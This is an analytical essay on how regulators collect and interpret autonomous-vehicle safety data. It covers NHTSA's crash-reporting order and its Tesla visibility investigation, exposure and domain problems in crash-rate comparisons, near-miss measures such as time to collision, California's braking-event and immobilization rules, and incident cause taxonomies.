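The first crash is the kind that NHTSA meant to exclude. The damage is below the reporting threshold, a second vehicle was involved, and the robotaxi did not strike anything. Usually the other driver was not paying attention, but the robotaxi may be stationary because it has just stopped abruptly for a plastic bag. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the vehicle is stationary, and notes that it will still receive reports of the severe cases. But if a software update made a fleet stop abruptly for harmless objects, a cluster of low-damage rear-end collisions could be the first sign. Under the 2023 rules, that cluster would have appeared in the monthly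 reports. The threshold also excludes some minor injuries. If a robotaxi passenger sees a family doctor about a stiff neck but does not go to hospital, the crash stays out of the federal data.

When a robotaxi hits a pole and no other vehicle is involved, any damage puts the crash in the monthly report, even $50 worth of paint. Only a touch that leaves no mark on either the pole or the car is exempt, because it does not count as a crash.

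The order counts an impact as a crash only if it results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. Read literally, it doesn't require a company to report a bump that leaves a cyclist and the bicycle unharmed. Yet striking a vulnerable road user is on the five-day list, which suggests that NHTSA wants to know about every such strike. If the bicycle is scratched, or the cyclist calls to report a bruise, the company must report the bump within five days. The company often can't know whether there was any harm, because the cyclist has ridden away. A cautious company that reports such bumps anyway will have more crashes on its record than one that follows the literal wording.

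In the fourth crash, the robotaxi counts as involved, even though it hit nothing, if its braking contributed to the collision or someone alleges that it did. If the two cars suffer only $800 of damage between them, neither exception applies, because the robotaxi was not alone and did not strike anything. The harder problem is that the company may not know the crash happened. The robotaxi may drive on, and if neither driver complains to the company, its servers could hold rear-camera footage of the collision that no software or person has marked as one.

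### Why NHTSA kept the order in 2026

NHTSA needed new approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to keep collecting the reports, and asked for public comments in March 2026. It received fourteen, four of them from one person. Most supported a three-year extension but wanted changes. In May, NHTSA responded to the comments and left the order unchanged.

One commenter asked NHTSA to drop the reporting requirement for Level 2 systems, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, asked for a filing deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and that companies could file early to avoid working on weekends.

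Others wanted more or better data. Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, argued for standard definitions, categories and metrics. Other proposals included total fleet mileage, independent verification, finer categories for the operational design domain and details such as traffic-signal timing. NHTSA declined all of these, along with a proposal to collect near misses. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and said that it could request further details, including mileage, once it was investigating. It also said that verification would delay the reports. It promised to consider presenting the data in ways that would help the public review them.

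Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) had earlier criticized the 2025 amendments to the order for dropping some required reports and doing little about underreporting. The group also had reason to be relieved that the programme survived, since one of the incoming president's transition teams had reportedly recommended abolishing it.

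NHTSA justifies the narrower order largely by the reduced reporting burden. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, 39% less than the 31,319 hours under the previous version. About 5,600 hours of that reduction come from eliminating categories of work. The rest comes from narrower requirements, better estimates and the expectation that experienced staff will work faster. NHTSA expects each report to take two hours of staff time, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager.

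These are small numbers for an industry this size. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, the entire burden equals the work of fewer than ten people across 106 companies, and the saving equals the work of about six. The Alliance and the Texas Department of Transportation raised concerns about the estimates, which may leave out some costs, such as keeping a lawyer on call. Even so, saving a few thousand hours a year is a weak reason to turn down information that would help find defects. NHTSA's better argument is that thousands of minor reports take up its staff's attention and that, in its experience, reports of "fender benders" are seldom useful.

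The current order runs for three years from its issue on April 24, 2025. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, listed as RIN 2127-AM63 in the federal rulemaking agenda. According to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, the agency had once intended to propose the rule well before April 2026, when the 2023 version of the order was due to expire. In late May 2026, NHTSA still described the rule as planned but had not published a proposal. The reporting duty will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA finishes the rule or renews the order by then.

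### From four crash reports to a defect investigation

An investigation of Tesla shows how NHTSA uses the reports. It concerns Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system. Cars using it are not robotaxis, but the same order covers their crash reports.

Four of the reports described crashes in reduced visibility. On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031, covering about 2.4 million Teslas. Investigators wanted to know whether the system could detect when its cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver in time, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed.

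Investigators closed that stage on March 18, 2026, with the findings in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). They had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

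Tesla filed its report on the fatal November 2023 crash on June 27, 2024, and started work the next day on an update to its detection of poor visibility. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002.

The standing order made a modest but hard-to-replace contribution by letting someone at NHTSA read four crash reports together and notice what they had in common. Four crashes among 2.4 million cars would not stand out in any table of crash rates. NHTSA learned about the causes, the extra crashes and the details of the update later, by questioning Tesla.

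The case also shows that reports can be incomplete when a manufacturer's records don't connect a crash to the system. Tesla told investigators that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to underreporting for part of the period.

### What crash counts cannot show

People also use the federal data to decide whose cars are safer, although NHTSA did not design the data for that purpose. Companies do not have to give NHTSA their mileage or fleet size, so the data consist of crash counts with no measure of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one case of a wider mistake, which is to compare systems using data collected for monitoring or compliance. Such data can be accurate and still fail to support the comparison.

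Comparing crash counts without mileage can make the fleet with the higher crash rate look safer. In an invented example, fleet A reports 60 crashes in a year over 30 million miles, and fleet B reports 12 over 2 million. B has one-fifth as many crashes but three times the crash rate, at 6 per million miles to A's 2. If crashes occur independently, the 95% range for the rate is about 1.5 to 2.6 for A and 3.1 to 10.5 for B, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

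Now suppose that B drives only in a city centre, while A drives 24 million of its miles on freeways.

| | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet A, freeway | 6 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Fleet A, city | 54 | 6 | 9 |
| Fleet B, city | 12 | 2 | 6 |

On city streets, B has the lower rate, although its 12 crashes are too few to be confident about that difference. The ranking has reversed twice without any change in the crashes. Lin and colleagues call the first problem an exposure mismatch and the second a domain mismatch.

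They describe two other problems that more mileage data would not fix. First, a reportable crash may not reflect how well the car drives. A robotaxi that another car rear-ends at a red light has had a reportable crash if the damage exceeds $1,000, even if it drove perfectly. Second, some companies learn about more of their cars' crashes than others. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. This makes comparisons between robotaxis and Level 2 cars especially poor, because a robotaxi operator owns its vehicles and receives their sensor data, while many Level 2 cars belong to private owners and send back little.

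The same problem affects comparisons over time. Companies reported every ADS crash until June 2025, when they became able to leave out many minor ones. A drop in monthly reported crashes at that point may therefore reflect the change in reporting rather than safer driving.

Better studies start with the number of miles driven. Lin and colleagues describe one by Kusano and colleagues that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo's later comparison of injury crashes takes the same approach with more than 270 million miles. The extra distance matters because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers had a certain type of crash once every million miles, they would have about seven in 7.14 million miles, enough to reveal a large difference. If they had a fatal crash once every 100 million miles, a fleet no safer than they are would still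 have a 93% chance of driving 7.14 million miles without one. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 300 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's larger total.

A fair comparison of crashes per mile needs a human benchmark that matches the robotaxis' streets, conditions and types of crash. Matching crash types is difficult because a robotaxi's sensors may record a scrape that a human driver would never report. Comparing all crashes will make robotaxis look worse than they are, so researchers have good reason to concentrate on outcomes that both groups report fairly reliably, such as air-bag deployments. Miles driven without a rider belong in a comparison of crashes with cyclists, since an empty car can still hit a cyclist, but including them in a comparison of passenger injuries would make Waymo look safer than it is.

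The people best placed to do these studies often work for the company being studied. Waymo has the mileage, sensor logs and context for each crash, but it also has an obvious interest in the result. Lin and colleagues do not think this invalidates Waymo's work, but they want outsiders to be able to see the definitions and assumptions and, where feasible, repeat the analysis. They propose an *evaluation contract*, in which evaluators specify the ability at issue, the outcome, the exposure, the operating conditions, the data source and the comparison group before interpreting any results. The contract includes no new statistical method and does not ensure that the assumptions are true, but it would stop a company from choosing between all miles and passenger miles after seeing which gave the better result.

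NHTSA could make independent checks much easier by requiring each ADS company to report monthly how many miles it drove in each state with the system engaged. The agency objects that collecting mileage would change the focus of the programme and add to the burden. The first objection is fair, because once NHTSA publishes rates, people will rank companies by them, and the rankings will often be wrong for the reasons above. But people already rank companies by raw counts, and a rough rate would mislead them less. The second objection is hard to accept when California already collects mileage from permit holders.

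## Near misses and where to set the reporting threshold

A crash count leaves out events such as the invented robotaxi's stop half a metre from a cyclist, even when mileage is included. These events are far more common than crashes, so a company could learn from them earlier, but someone first has to decide which ones to report.

### How slight is "slightly"?

A near miss is defined counterfactually, as an event that caused no harm but could have if circumstances had differed slightly. The cyclist's case is easy to judge. At 25 mph, or about 11.2 metres per second, the car would have hit the bicycle if it had started the same braking a twentieth of a second later.

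A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if things had gone slightly differently. When two cars pass in opposite directions on a narrow road, a small turn of either steering wheel would cause a head-on collision, but nobody calls that a near miss because drivers almost never make that turn. "Slightly" must therefore mean something like "in a way that could easily have happened". On that reading, an event is a near miss if harm occurs in more than some share of its plausible variations. Someone still has to choose the share and the variations. If a car brakes for a cyclist, an analyst could vary only the moment of braking, or also the cyclist's speed, the grip of the road and whether the cyclist looked round. Severity matters too, since a 2% chance of killing someone deserves more attention than a 20% chance of a scratched bumper.

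The people involved would also judge the same event differently. The cyclist is sure they nearly died, while the passenger, who was looking at a phone, noticed only a jolt. An engineer who simulates a thousand variations of the event might get 40 crashes or 400, depending on how the simulated cyclist reacts. The simulation provides the most detail, but the company wrote it and has an interest in the result.

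In its 2026 response to comments, NHTSA grouped near misses with "successful automated interventions where no physical impact occurred". That category also includes a robotaxi slowing in good time for a pedestrian, which may happen hundreds of times a day. A reporting rule that did not separate these routine interventions from near misses would produce a huge number of reports about normal driving.

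### Measuring how close it was

Traffic engineers avoid some arguments about what counts as a near miss by measuring how close in time two road users came to colliding, or how hard one of them had to brake.

*Time to collision* is the time left before impact if neither road user changes speed or direction:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If a robotaxi at 15 m/s is 20 metres behind a van at 5 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the time to collision is 2 seconds. The measure fails when the gap is not closing. If two cars are both travelling at 30 m/s, five metres apart, the time to collision is infinite, but the rear car will crash if the front car brakes hard.

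*Post-encroachment time* applies when two paths cross:

post-encroachment time = time the second road user arrives at the crossing point − time the first one leaves it

If a pedestrian clears the robotaxi's path at 10.0 seconds and the front bumper gets there at 11.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Calculating this doesn't require guessing what anyone would have done. But it would miss the cyclist's case, because the car stopped short and reached the crossing point only after the cyclist had ridden off.

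*Required deceleration* is the steady braking that would just avoid contact with something ahead that keeps a constant speed:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

Suppose the robotaxi braked at 7 m/s² for a cyclist crossing its lane. It would have needed 8.9 metres to stop, so if it started braking 9.4 metres away, it would have stopped half a metre short of the cyclist. Stopping within 9.4 metres required at least 6.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop. One second earlier, the gap was 20.6 metres and a firm stop at 3.0 m/s² would have been enough, so the emergency stop was needed only because the car responded late.

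Time to collision and required deceleration can rank events differently. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. With 2 seconds left, the robotaxi behind the van needs to brake at only 2.5 m/s², while a car closing at 25 m/s on a freeway queue needs to brake at 6.25 m/s². A company that flagged everything under 2 seconds would treat the two alike.

All of these measures require a gap or a position, and the live log has neither for any moment before the software detected the cyclist. An analyst would have to reconstruct the missing value from the raw sensor data.

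### California's braking events

California instead chose to measure the car's response. Under the California DMV's rules, a company must report a braking event when a test vehicle's ADS brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, slowing the vehicle by at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph), on a road with a posted limit of 35 mph or higher. The next table applies these thresholds to five bursts of steady braking on such a road.

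| Braking | Speed lost | Reportable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s at 6 m/s² | 3.0 m/s | Yes |
| 0.5 s at 5.5 m/s² | 2.75 m/s | No, too little speed lost |
| 0.6 s at 5.5 m/s² | 3.3 m/s | Yes |
| 0.4 s at 8 m/s² | 3.2 m/s | No, too short |
| 2 s at 4.5 m/s² | 9.0 m/s | No, too gentle |

Real braking builds up and tails off, which leaves some doubt about borderline events. If a car brakes at 5.5 m/s² for half a second and then at 2 m/s² for another second, it loses 4.75 m/s in total, but only 2.75 m/s during the hard braking. Under the wording, only the hard braking seems to count. A company that counted the whole manoeuvre would report more events from identical driving.

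The California DMV's first version, set out in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), was broader. It covered braking above 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) with a speed drop of 7 mph in one second, on any public road. The force and speed-loss thresholds have barely changed since then, but a brief peak in braking force is no longer enough, and braking on slower streets no longer counts.

The California DMV gave two reasons for narrowing the rule. It feared that over-reporting "benign safety maneuvers", which might show that a car had responded well, could mislead the public about safety. It also argued that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads.

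San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA (2025), accepted that the DMV could not analyse an unlimited volume of data, and that hard braking can reflect either excellent or unduly risky driving. But it pointed out that almost no streets in the city, apart from freeways, have limits of 35 mph or more. The place with the most automated driving in California would therefore probably produce no braking reports. Pedestrians and cyclists can die when a car hits them at less than 35 mph, and they are rarely on freeways. The agency asked the DMV to at least include braking for a possible conflict with a vulnerable road user on any road, but the adopted rule does not include it.

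The two agencies were thinking of different dangers. Hard braking on a fast road endangers the people behind, while on a city street it often means the car came too close to someone in front. The speed threshold suits the first danger but removes most of the evidence about the second, so San Francisco had the better argument. The exception it proposed would have added few reports about plastic bags, because the software already records what kind of object it braked for.

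The speed limit also makes it hard to calculate a braking-event rate, because companies report braking events only from faster roads but report test miles from all roads combined. If two fleets each drove 100,000 miles and had one braking event per 10,000 miles on fast roads, a fleet that did 90% of its driving on those roads would report nine events, while one that did 10% would report one. The SFMTA had asked for mileage by county and large city, which would have helped a little, but the DMV did not adopt the request.

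The individual reports are more useful than the totals. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* includes the type of object the system perceived, its distance and closing speed when braking was triggered, the speed lost, and the highest braking rate averaged over half a second. An official can use these fields to calculate the time to collision and the required deceleration. If the required deceleration was 2.5 m/s² and the car braked at 7 m/s², it probably overreacted. If both figures were near 7 m/s², the car needed to brake that hard by then, either because the hazard appeared suddenly or because the software detected it late. The DMV would need the sensor data to tell which. Reports marked "no recognized object" should be reviewed separately, since the car may have braked unnecessarily.

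Even without the speed limit, braking would be an incomplete measure of near misses. A car that never detects a cyclist and passes 20 centimetres from the handlebars does not brake, so braking data would not include that near miss.

### Immobilizations

Reporting on driverless cars also needs to count failures that end in a stop. When a test vehicle with a safety driver gets stuck, the driver takes over and moves it. A driverless vehicle stays where it is, and its ADS may remain engaged, so a count of deactivations could miss the event. According to the California DMV, reports of such stops began to arrive as driverless operations grew in 2021 and 2022, though companies were not required to report them to the DMV. In December 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of similar events at Cruise, then a robotaxi operator.

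California now counts a stop as an immobilization if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away, in person or remotely. The California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) lists interference by the public, mapping problems and lost network connections as possible causes.

Whether such a stop is a near miss depends on where it happens and how long it lasts. A robotaxi stuck on a quiet street at 3 a.m. may inconvenience nobody, but one stuck outside a fire station could lead to a death. Companies must therefore report how many minutes the stop lasted and whether the vehicle stood on rail tracks, blocked an emergency vehicle or station, or interfered with an emergency scene. They must also say whether several of their vehicles became stuck within 50 metres of each other. Emergency crews have already encountered such clusters. The SFMTA describes firefighters who arrived at an overturned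 car near a freeway on-ramp, found as many as five or six autonomous vehicles lined up close to it, and had to build barriers in case the vehicles moved.

The definition's weakness is that it depends on how a stop ends. A robotaxi that an employee drives away after three minutes counts as immobilized, but one that blocks a lane for 25 minutes until a remote assistant finds it a way out apparently does not, because nobody had to drive it. Before the DMV adopted the rule, the SFMTA warned it about long waits for remote help and objected that the definition covers only stops in an "active" travel lane. That word lets companies decide, for example, whether the apron of a fire station counts when no engine is leaving. The adopted text keeps the word and sets no time limit.

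A duration threshold for reporting stops would be easy to add. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's remote staff helped at more than 160,000 stops in one quarter. That is too many to report one by one, and most were presumably short. If companies reported every stop of more than, say, five minutes in a traffic lane, regardless of what ended it, the DMV would learn about the stops that other road users notice.

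### Do near misses predict crashes?

A company can learn from a near miss even if it doesn't help predict crashes. The cyclist's case exposed a fault, and the engineers can fix it without knowing how many such events precede a crash. Prediction matters when a company or regulator uses the number of near misses to measure safety.

The California DMV justified its threshold for braking events with research on human drivers. It noted that Feng and colleagues (2023) regard hard braking as a typical sign that a driver had too little time to react. Kamla and colleagues (2018) reviewed earlier studies and found that thresholds for cars in urban areas cluster around 0.5 g. Mao and colleagues (2021) used data from the second Strategic Highway Research Program, which recorded volunteers' everyday driving, and found that a threshold of 0.47 g (4.6 m/s²) identified the most problem drivers. The DMV also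 cited American Family Insurance, which has found that customers who more often brake hard have a greater risk of an accident.

This is reasonable support for a threshold near 5 m/s², but only for human drivers. Drivers who often brake hard tend to be inattentive or to follow too closely, and the same habits cause crashes. A robotaxi may instead brake hard because it detected something late, reacted faster than a person would have, or mistook steam for a wall, and these causes have very different implications for crash risk. The studies also identify risky individuals in a varied population, whereas the cars in a robotaxi fleet largely run the same driving software. Finally, the evidence on urban thresholds is a poor fit for a rule that excludes most urban streets.

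*Traffic-conflict studies* compare places instead of drivers. Observers or cameras count near misses at a set of junctions, and researchers check whether the junctions with more near misses also have more crashes. Differences in traffic volume alone can produce this pattern. If one junction has five times the near misses, crashes and traffic of another, a vehicle count would have predicted the difference in crashes just as well. A convincing study has to show that near misses predict crashes among places with similar traffic.

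A robotaxi company could test this by comparing software versions on the same streets. Suppose the old version has two crashes per million miles and the new one has four. After two million miles with each, the company would expect four crashes and eight, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. If near misses are a hundred times as common and rise in proportion, it would expect 400 and 800, a gap that chance would be very unlikely to explain. This is the best argument for counting near misses, but the scarcity of crashes also makes it hard to prove that near misses predict them.

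*Extreme value methods* try to get around the shortage of crashes. Researchers take the closest encounters, fit a curve to how quickly they thin out as they get closer, and extend the curve to the point of contact. With post-encroachment time, contact corresponds to zero. If an analyst studies encounters below 1.5 seconds and calls the shortfall *y* (so that a time of 1.2 seconds gives *y* = 0.3), a common formula for the tail is

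share of encounters with a shortfall of at least y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

The prediction is sensitive to the fitted parameters, as an invented example shows. With ξ at zero and σ at 0.20 seconds, the predicted share of encounters that end in contact (*y* = 1.5) is about 0.55 per thousand. With σ at 0.25 seconds, it is 2.5 per thousand, more than four times as high. An analyst with only 20 close encounters could easily be wrong by that much. The shape parameter has an even larger effect; if σ stays at 0.20 seconds and ξ is −0.1, the prediction falls to about one in a million. A large fleet can estimate both parameters far better than a researcher with a camera at one junction, but the result is still an extrapolation.

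It also assumes that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a car that tends to leave small gaps, but less so for software that gives 99,999 cyclists plenty of room and does not detect the next one, since the ordinary encounters contain no hint of the failure. In some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA investigated, the system never detected the vehicle ahead. A curve fitted to Tesla's normal following distances might not have predicted those crashes.

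People who want companies to report near misses often cite the *accident triangle*. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for each major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. The rough pattern is unsurprising, because mild events usually outnumber severe ones. The contested claim is that mild and severe events share causes, so that reducing the number of mild events will reduce the number of severe ones in proportion.

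Reducing the total number of near misses does not guarantee fewer serious crashes. Suppose a fleet makes 3,000 hard stops in a year, 2,900 for plastic bags and 100 for cyclists whom the software detected late. An update that stops the cars from braking for bags would cut the total by 97% but leave the cyclists in as much danger as before. NHTSA's experience that minor-damage reports seldom help its investigations also counts against the strong version of the triangle, though only weakly, because the agency was looking for defects, not testing a ratio. A company should expect fewer serious crashes only from reducing the near misses that share a cause with them.

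### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold catches more real problems but also more false alarms, and someone has to review every report. In another invented example, a fleet's cars brake noticeably 10,000 times in a month, 100 of these events reveal a real problem, and each review takes ten minutes.

| Trigger | Events flagged | Problems found | False alarms | Problems missed | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
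| Above 7 m/s² | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 10 hours |
| Above 5 m/s² | 600 | 70 | 530 | 30 | 100 hours |
| Above 3 m/s² | 5,000 | 95 | 4,905 | 5 | 833 hours |

Lowering the trigger from 7 to 5 m/s² finds 40 more problems for 90 hours of work, or a little over two hours each. Lowering it again to 3 m/s² finds only 25 more, at 29 hours each. At $126.29 an hour, the average labour cost NHTSA uses for crash reports, each extra problem costs about $280 in the first step and $3,700 in the second. $3,700 is a low price for finding a problem that could have killed someone, but a high one for yet another example of a fault the engineers already know about.

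To learn about a fault, a company needs to catch at least one of the events it causes. If the highest threshold catches 30% of those events and the fault occurs ten times, the chance of catching at least one is 97%. If it occurs twice, the chance is 51%. Large fleets can therefore find common faults even with a fairly high threshold, but rare faults call for a lower one. The calculation assumes that each event has the same chance of crossing the threshold. A fault that always makes the car brake at 4 m/s² will never cross a threshold of 5 m/s², no matter how often it occurs.

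### Would near-miss reports cost too much?

NHTSA rejected near-miss reporting in 2026, saying it would increase the burden on companies. It certainly would if companies had to use the agency's existing crash form. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and costs $252.58, and it expects about 5,425 reports of ADS crashes a year. If companies also reported ten near misses for each crash, with the same effort per report, they would spend an extra 108,500 hours and $13.7 million a year. That is more than five times the burden of the entire standing order, including its Level 2 reports.

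But nobody has to use that form. NHTSA notes in the same document that ADS vehicles usually have several sensors and relatively advanced recording and telemetry. A computer can search the logs for hard braking or a short time to collision and fill in the date, position, speeds and distances without an engineer. California designed its braking report this way. After manufacturers complained about manual work, the California DMV limited the object field to what the system had recognised. It also dropped a requirement that companies applying for driverless permits explain the causes of each braking event and what they had done about them.

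California's example also shows what is lost when reporting is automated. The explanation of causes was the most useful part for anyone trying to learn from the reports, and it had to come from a person. An automatic report repeats the software's mistakes, so if the software mistook a child for a bin, the report will list a bin. Automatic logging gives a regulator an index of events with little effort, and the regulator can choose a few of them to investigate properly.

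Some of the burden would remain. Half of the two hours that NHTSA allows for each crash report goes to managers and a lawyer. Companies would probably still want them to check data before sending it to a regulator, though they could check one monthly file instead of thousands of forms. Volkswagen told the DMV that manufacturers have limited access to the relevant data from privately owned cars, which is a good reason to begin with robotaxi fleets.

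The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG), a business association, objected to California's reports even in their reduced form. It called the volume of data highly burdensome for a young industry and pointed out that the state had no baseline from human-driven lorries to compare it with. The missing baseline makes it difficult to show that automated lorries brake hard less often than human drivers do, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding out why one of them braked for an overpass.

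NHTSA's argument for refusing therefore applies to a long form for every near miss, but not to a short automatic log. The agency could still object that it lacks the staff to read the logs. That would be a more serious objection, though it concerns NHTSA's budget more than the burden on companies.

### Numbers, judgement and tiers

A numerical trigger treats all companies alike and leaves them little room to explain an event away. NHTSA's definition of a crash mostly does the same. By contrast, the SFMTA criticised California's definition of a system failure, calling the term "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than "disengagement". But a company can stay below a numerical threshold without driving more safely, for instance by tuning its cars to brake at just under 5 m/s².

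People can notice events that no one thought to measure. San Francisco's police and traffic officers often report that autonomous vehicles pull around them while the officers are trying to close a lane. A car may do this slowly and smoothly, so its speed, braking and clearance all look normal, but an officer can see at once that it has failed to recognise the closure. Safety drivers, passengers and remote assistants can notice similar errors, but they differ in what alarms them, and a company can overrule them.

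The sensible approach is to combine a numerical threshold with human judgment, letting people add events to the record but not remove them. Any event that crosses the threshold is recorded automatically, and so is any event that a safety driver, police officer or passenger considers dangerous. An analyst may later mark an event as harmless, but it stays in the record.

A single threshold also ties together what a company records, what it reviews and what it tells the regulator. A tiered scheme sets a separate threshold for each. In the example above, the company could log all 5,000 events above 3 m/s², review the 600 above 5 m/s², and review a random tenth of the 4,400 in between. This would take about 173 hours, compared with 833 to review all 5,000. The company would find the same 70 problems as with the middle threshold and, on average, two or three of the 25 just below it. The chance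 of finding at least one of those 25 is 93%. An analyst who finds one can then search the full log for others like it, which would be impossible if the company had discarded everything below 5 m/s².

The regulator would receive only the serious events, the totals for each tier and the results of the random sample. It should choose the sample itself, because a company that picks its own examples can leave out the embarrassing ones. The scheme should also require companies to keep sensor recordings of near misses, because without them the regulator would have only numbers for the events it samples. California requires companies to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and keep it for three years, but its braking rule has no such requirement.

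Tiers would also address the DMV's fear that braking data might mislead the public. That fear is a reason to be careful about publishing the data, but it does not justify leaving city streets out of the log. The DMV might not be able to keep everything it collects private, because California's public records law may require it to disclose what companies submit. Having companies keep the full log, and giving officials the right to inspect and sample it, would avoid most of that problem.

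## Incident taxonomies: how events are classified

Someone has to classify each logged event. A *taxonomy* is a set of categories with rules for assigning events to them, and it determines which events an engineer will see together.

### What makes a taxonomy useful for learning

A taxonomy meant for learning should group events that the same change would prevent. "Struck a parked car" is a poor category because it groups events that need different fixes. One robotaxi may clip a mirror because its map is out of date, and another because its brakes are worn. Conversely, a late response to a person stepping out from behind a van can end in a near miss or a death, but the same fix applies to both.

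Outcome and cause need separate fields. If a single field offers both "collision" and "software fault", an analyst coding a collision caused by a software fault has to leave one out, which makes the counts of both unreliable.

The categories also have to be clear enough that two people would classify the same event the same way. Otherwise, a rise in "planning errors" after an update may only reflect how a new analyst classifies events.

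Even a clear taxonomy captures only some aspects of an event. The table classifies the invented near miss with the cyclist by five different criteria.

| Basis | Entry | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | No injury or damage | Counting harm |
| Circumstance | Cyclist emerging from behind a parked van | Designing tests |
| Failing component | Perception | Finding the team that can fix it |
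| Human or organizational contribution | Pre-release tests had no cyclists hidden by vans | Changing how the company works |
| Potential severity | Serious injury or death | Deciding what to investigate first |

Companies can easily neglect the fourth row. An engineer who classifies an incident as "perception" has found something to repair, but if nobody asks why the tests missed the fault, the next one of this kind will also reach the road.

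The same scale can measure both actual and potential severity. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, has four classes, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries that are fatal or where survival is uncertain. In 2020, Waymo's engineers applied these classes to actual contacts and to contacts that occurred only in simulations of what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. This lets a company rank a near miss as more severe than a scraped bumper, though a grade based on a simulation is much easier to dispute than one based on a hospital record.

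### California's cause categories

California's system failure reports require a description of the underlying cause. The California DMV lists nine categories for it:

- software issues, with the type
- hardware issues, with the type
- lost communication
- weather
- construction
- the state of the road or the traffic
- what other road users did
- collisions
- any other emergency

The first two categories concern the vehicle, while most of the others describe its surroundings. If heavy rain blinds a sensor and the software does not slow the car, "weather", "hardware" and "software" are all defensible labels. "Collisions" could mean either a crash on the road ahead that confused the system, which is a circumstance, or a crash involving the test vehicle, which is an outcome. The word comes from the old disengagement rule, which required companies to mention weather, road or traffic conditions,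 construction, emergencies, and accidents or collisions.

The department had considered something much better. Marked-up rules that the California DMV (2026) published in January include a deleted section with 22 categories of cause in four groups:

- *Software discrepancies* had separate entries for mapping, perception, prediction and motion planning.
- *Lower-level technical faults* covered hardware and the control of the vehicle's motion.
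- *Violations of the operational design domain* included weather, lighting and obstructions in the vehicle's path.
- *Actions by others* distinguished, for example, pedestrians, cyclists, first responders and animals.

Companies would have named a primary cause and any secondary cause, given the software version, and said who started the disengagement. The department dropped the scheme along with disengagement reporting, but its objection was that many disengagements were routine, not that the scheme classified causes badly. It could have kept the 22 categories for system failures. Companies now have to name the type of software issue, but they choose the wording, so one company may call an issue "planning" when another would call it "prediction".

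### What researchers extracted from the old reports

Companies described the causes of disengagements in their own words, and some descriptions were very short. Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready" in 2015, and Tesla wrote "Follower Output Invalid" in 2016. An Uber entry from 2018 reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which covers almost any reason a driver might have for taking over.

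Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, tried to turn this text into data. They collected the reports from 2014 to 2020, many of them scanned forms, and used character recognition to read them. They had 14,282 reports left after removing descriptions of fewer than five words and the reports from Apple and Uber, which were repetitive.

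Three student workers marked the words in the descriptions that expressed a cause or an effect, and sorted the causes into nine categories. The researchers then trained a language model called ELECTRA to do the same. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.90 at finding causes and effects. A version that also had to assign the category in the same step scored 0.75, so categorizing a cause is evidently harder than finding the phrase that names it.

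The researchers could compare 9,511 disengagements by initiator and cause. About 76% of the causes lay in the automated driving system, and test drivers started 82% of the disengagements. The causes differed greatly depending on who started them.

| Cause | Started by the system (1,750) | Started by the driver (7,761) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 18% | 13% |
| Localization and mapping | 6% | 3% |
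| Planning | 44% | 18% |
| Control | 4% | 30% |
| General system fault | 25% | 7% |
| The test driver, for instance discomfort | 0% | 20% |
| Other drivers, environment and other causes | 3% | 9% |

A planner that fails to deliver a path in time can trigger an alarm automatically, while a driver can feel a jerky turn that the software may not flag. But drivers may also report a symptom rather than its cause, such as blaming control for late braking when the fault was in perception. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

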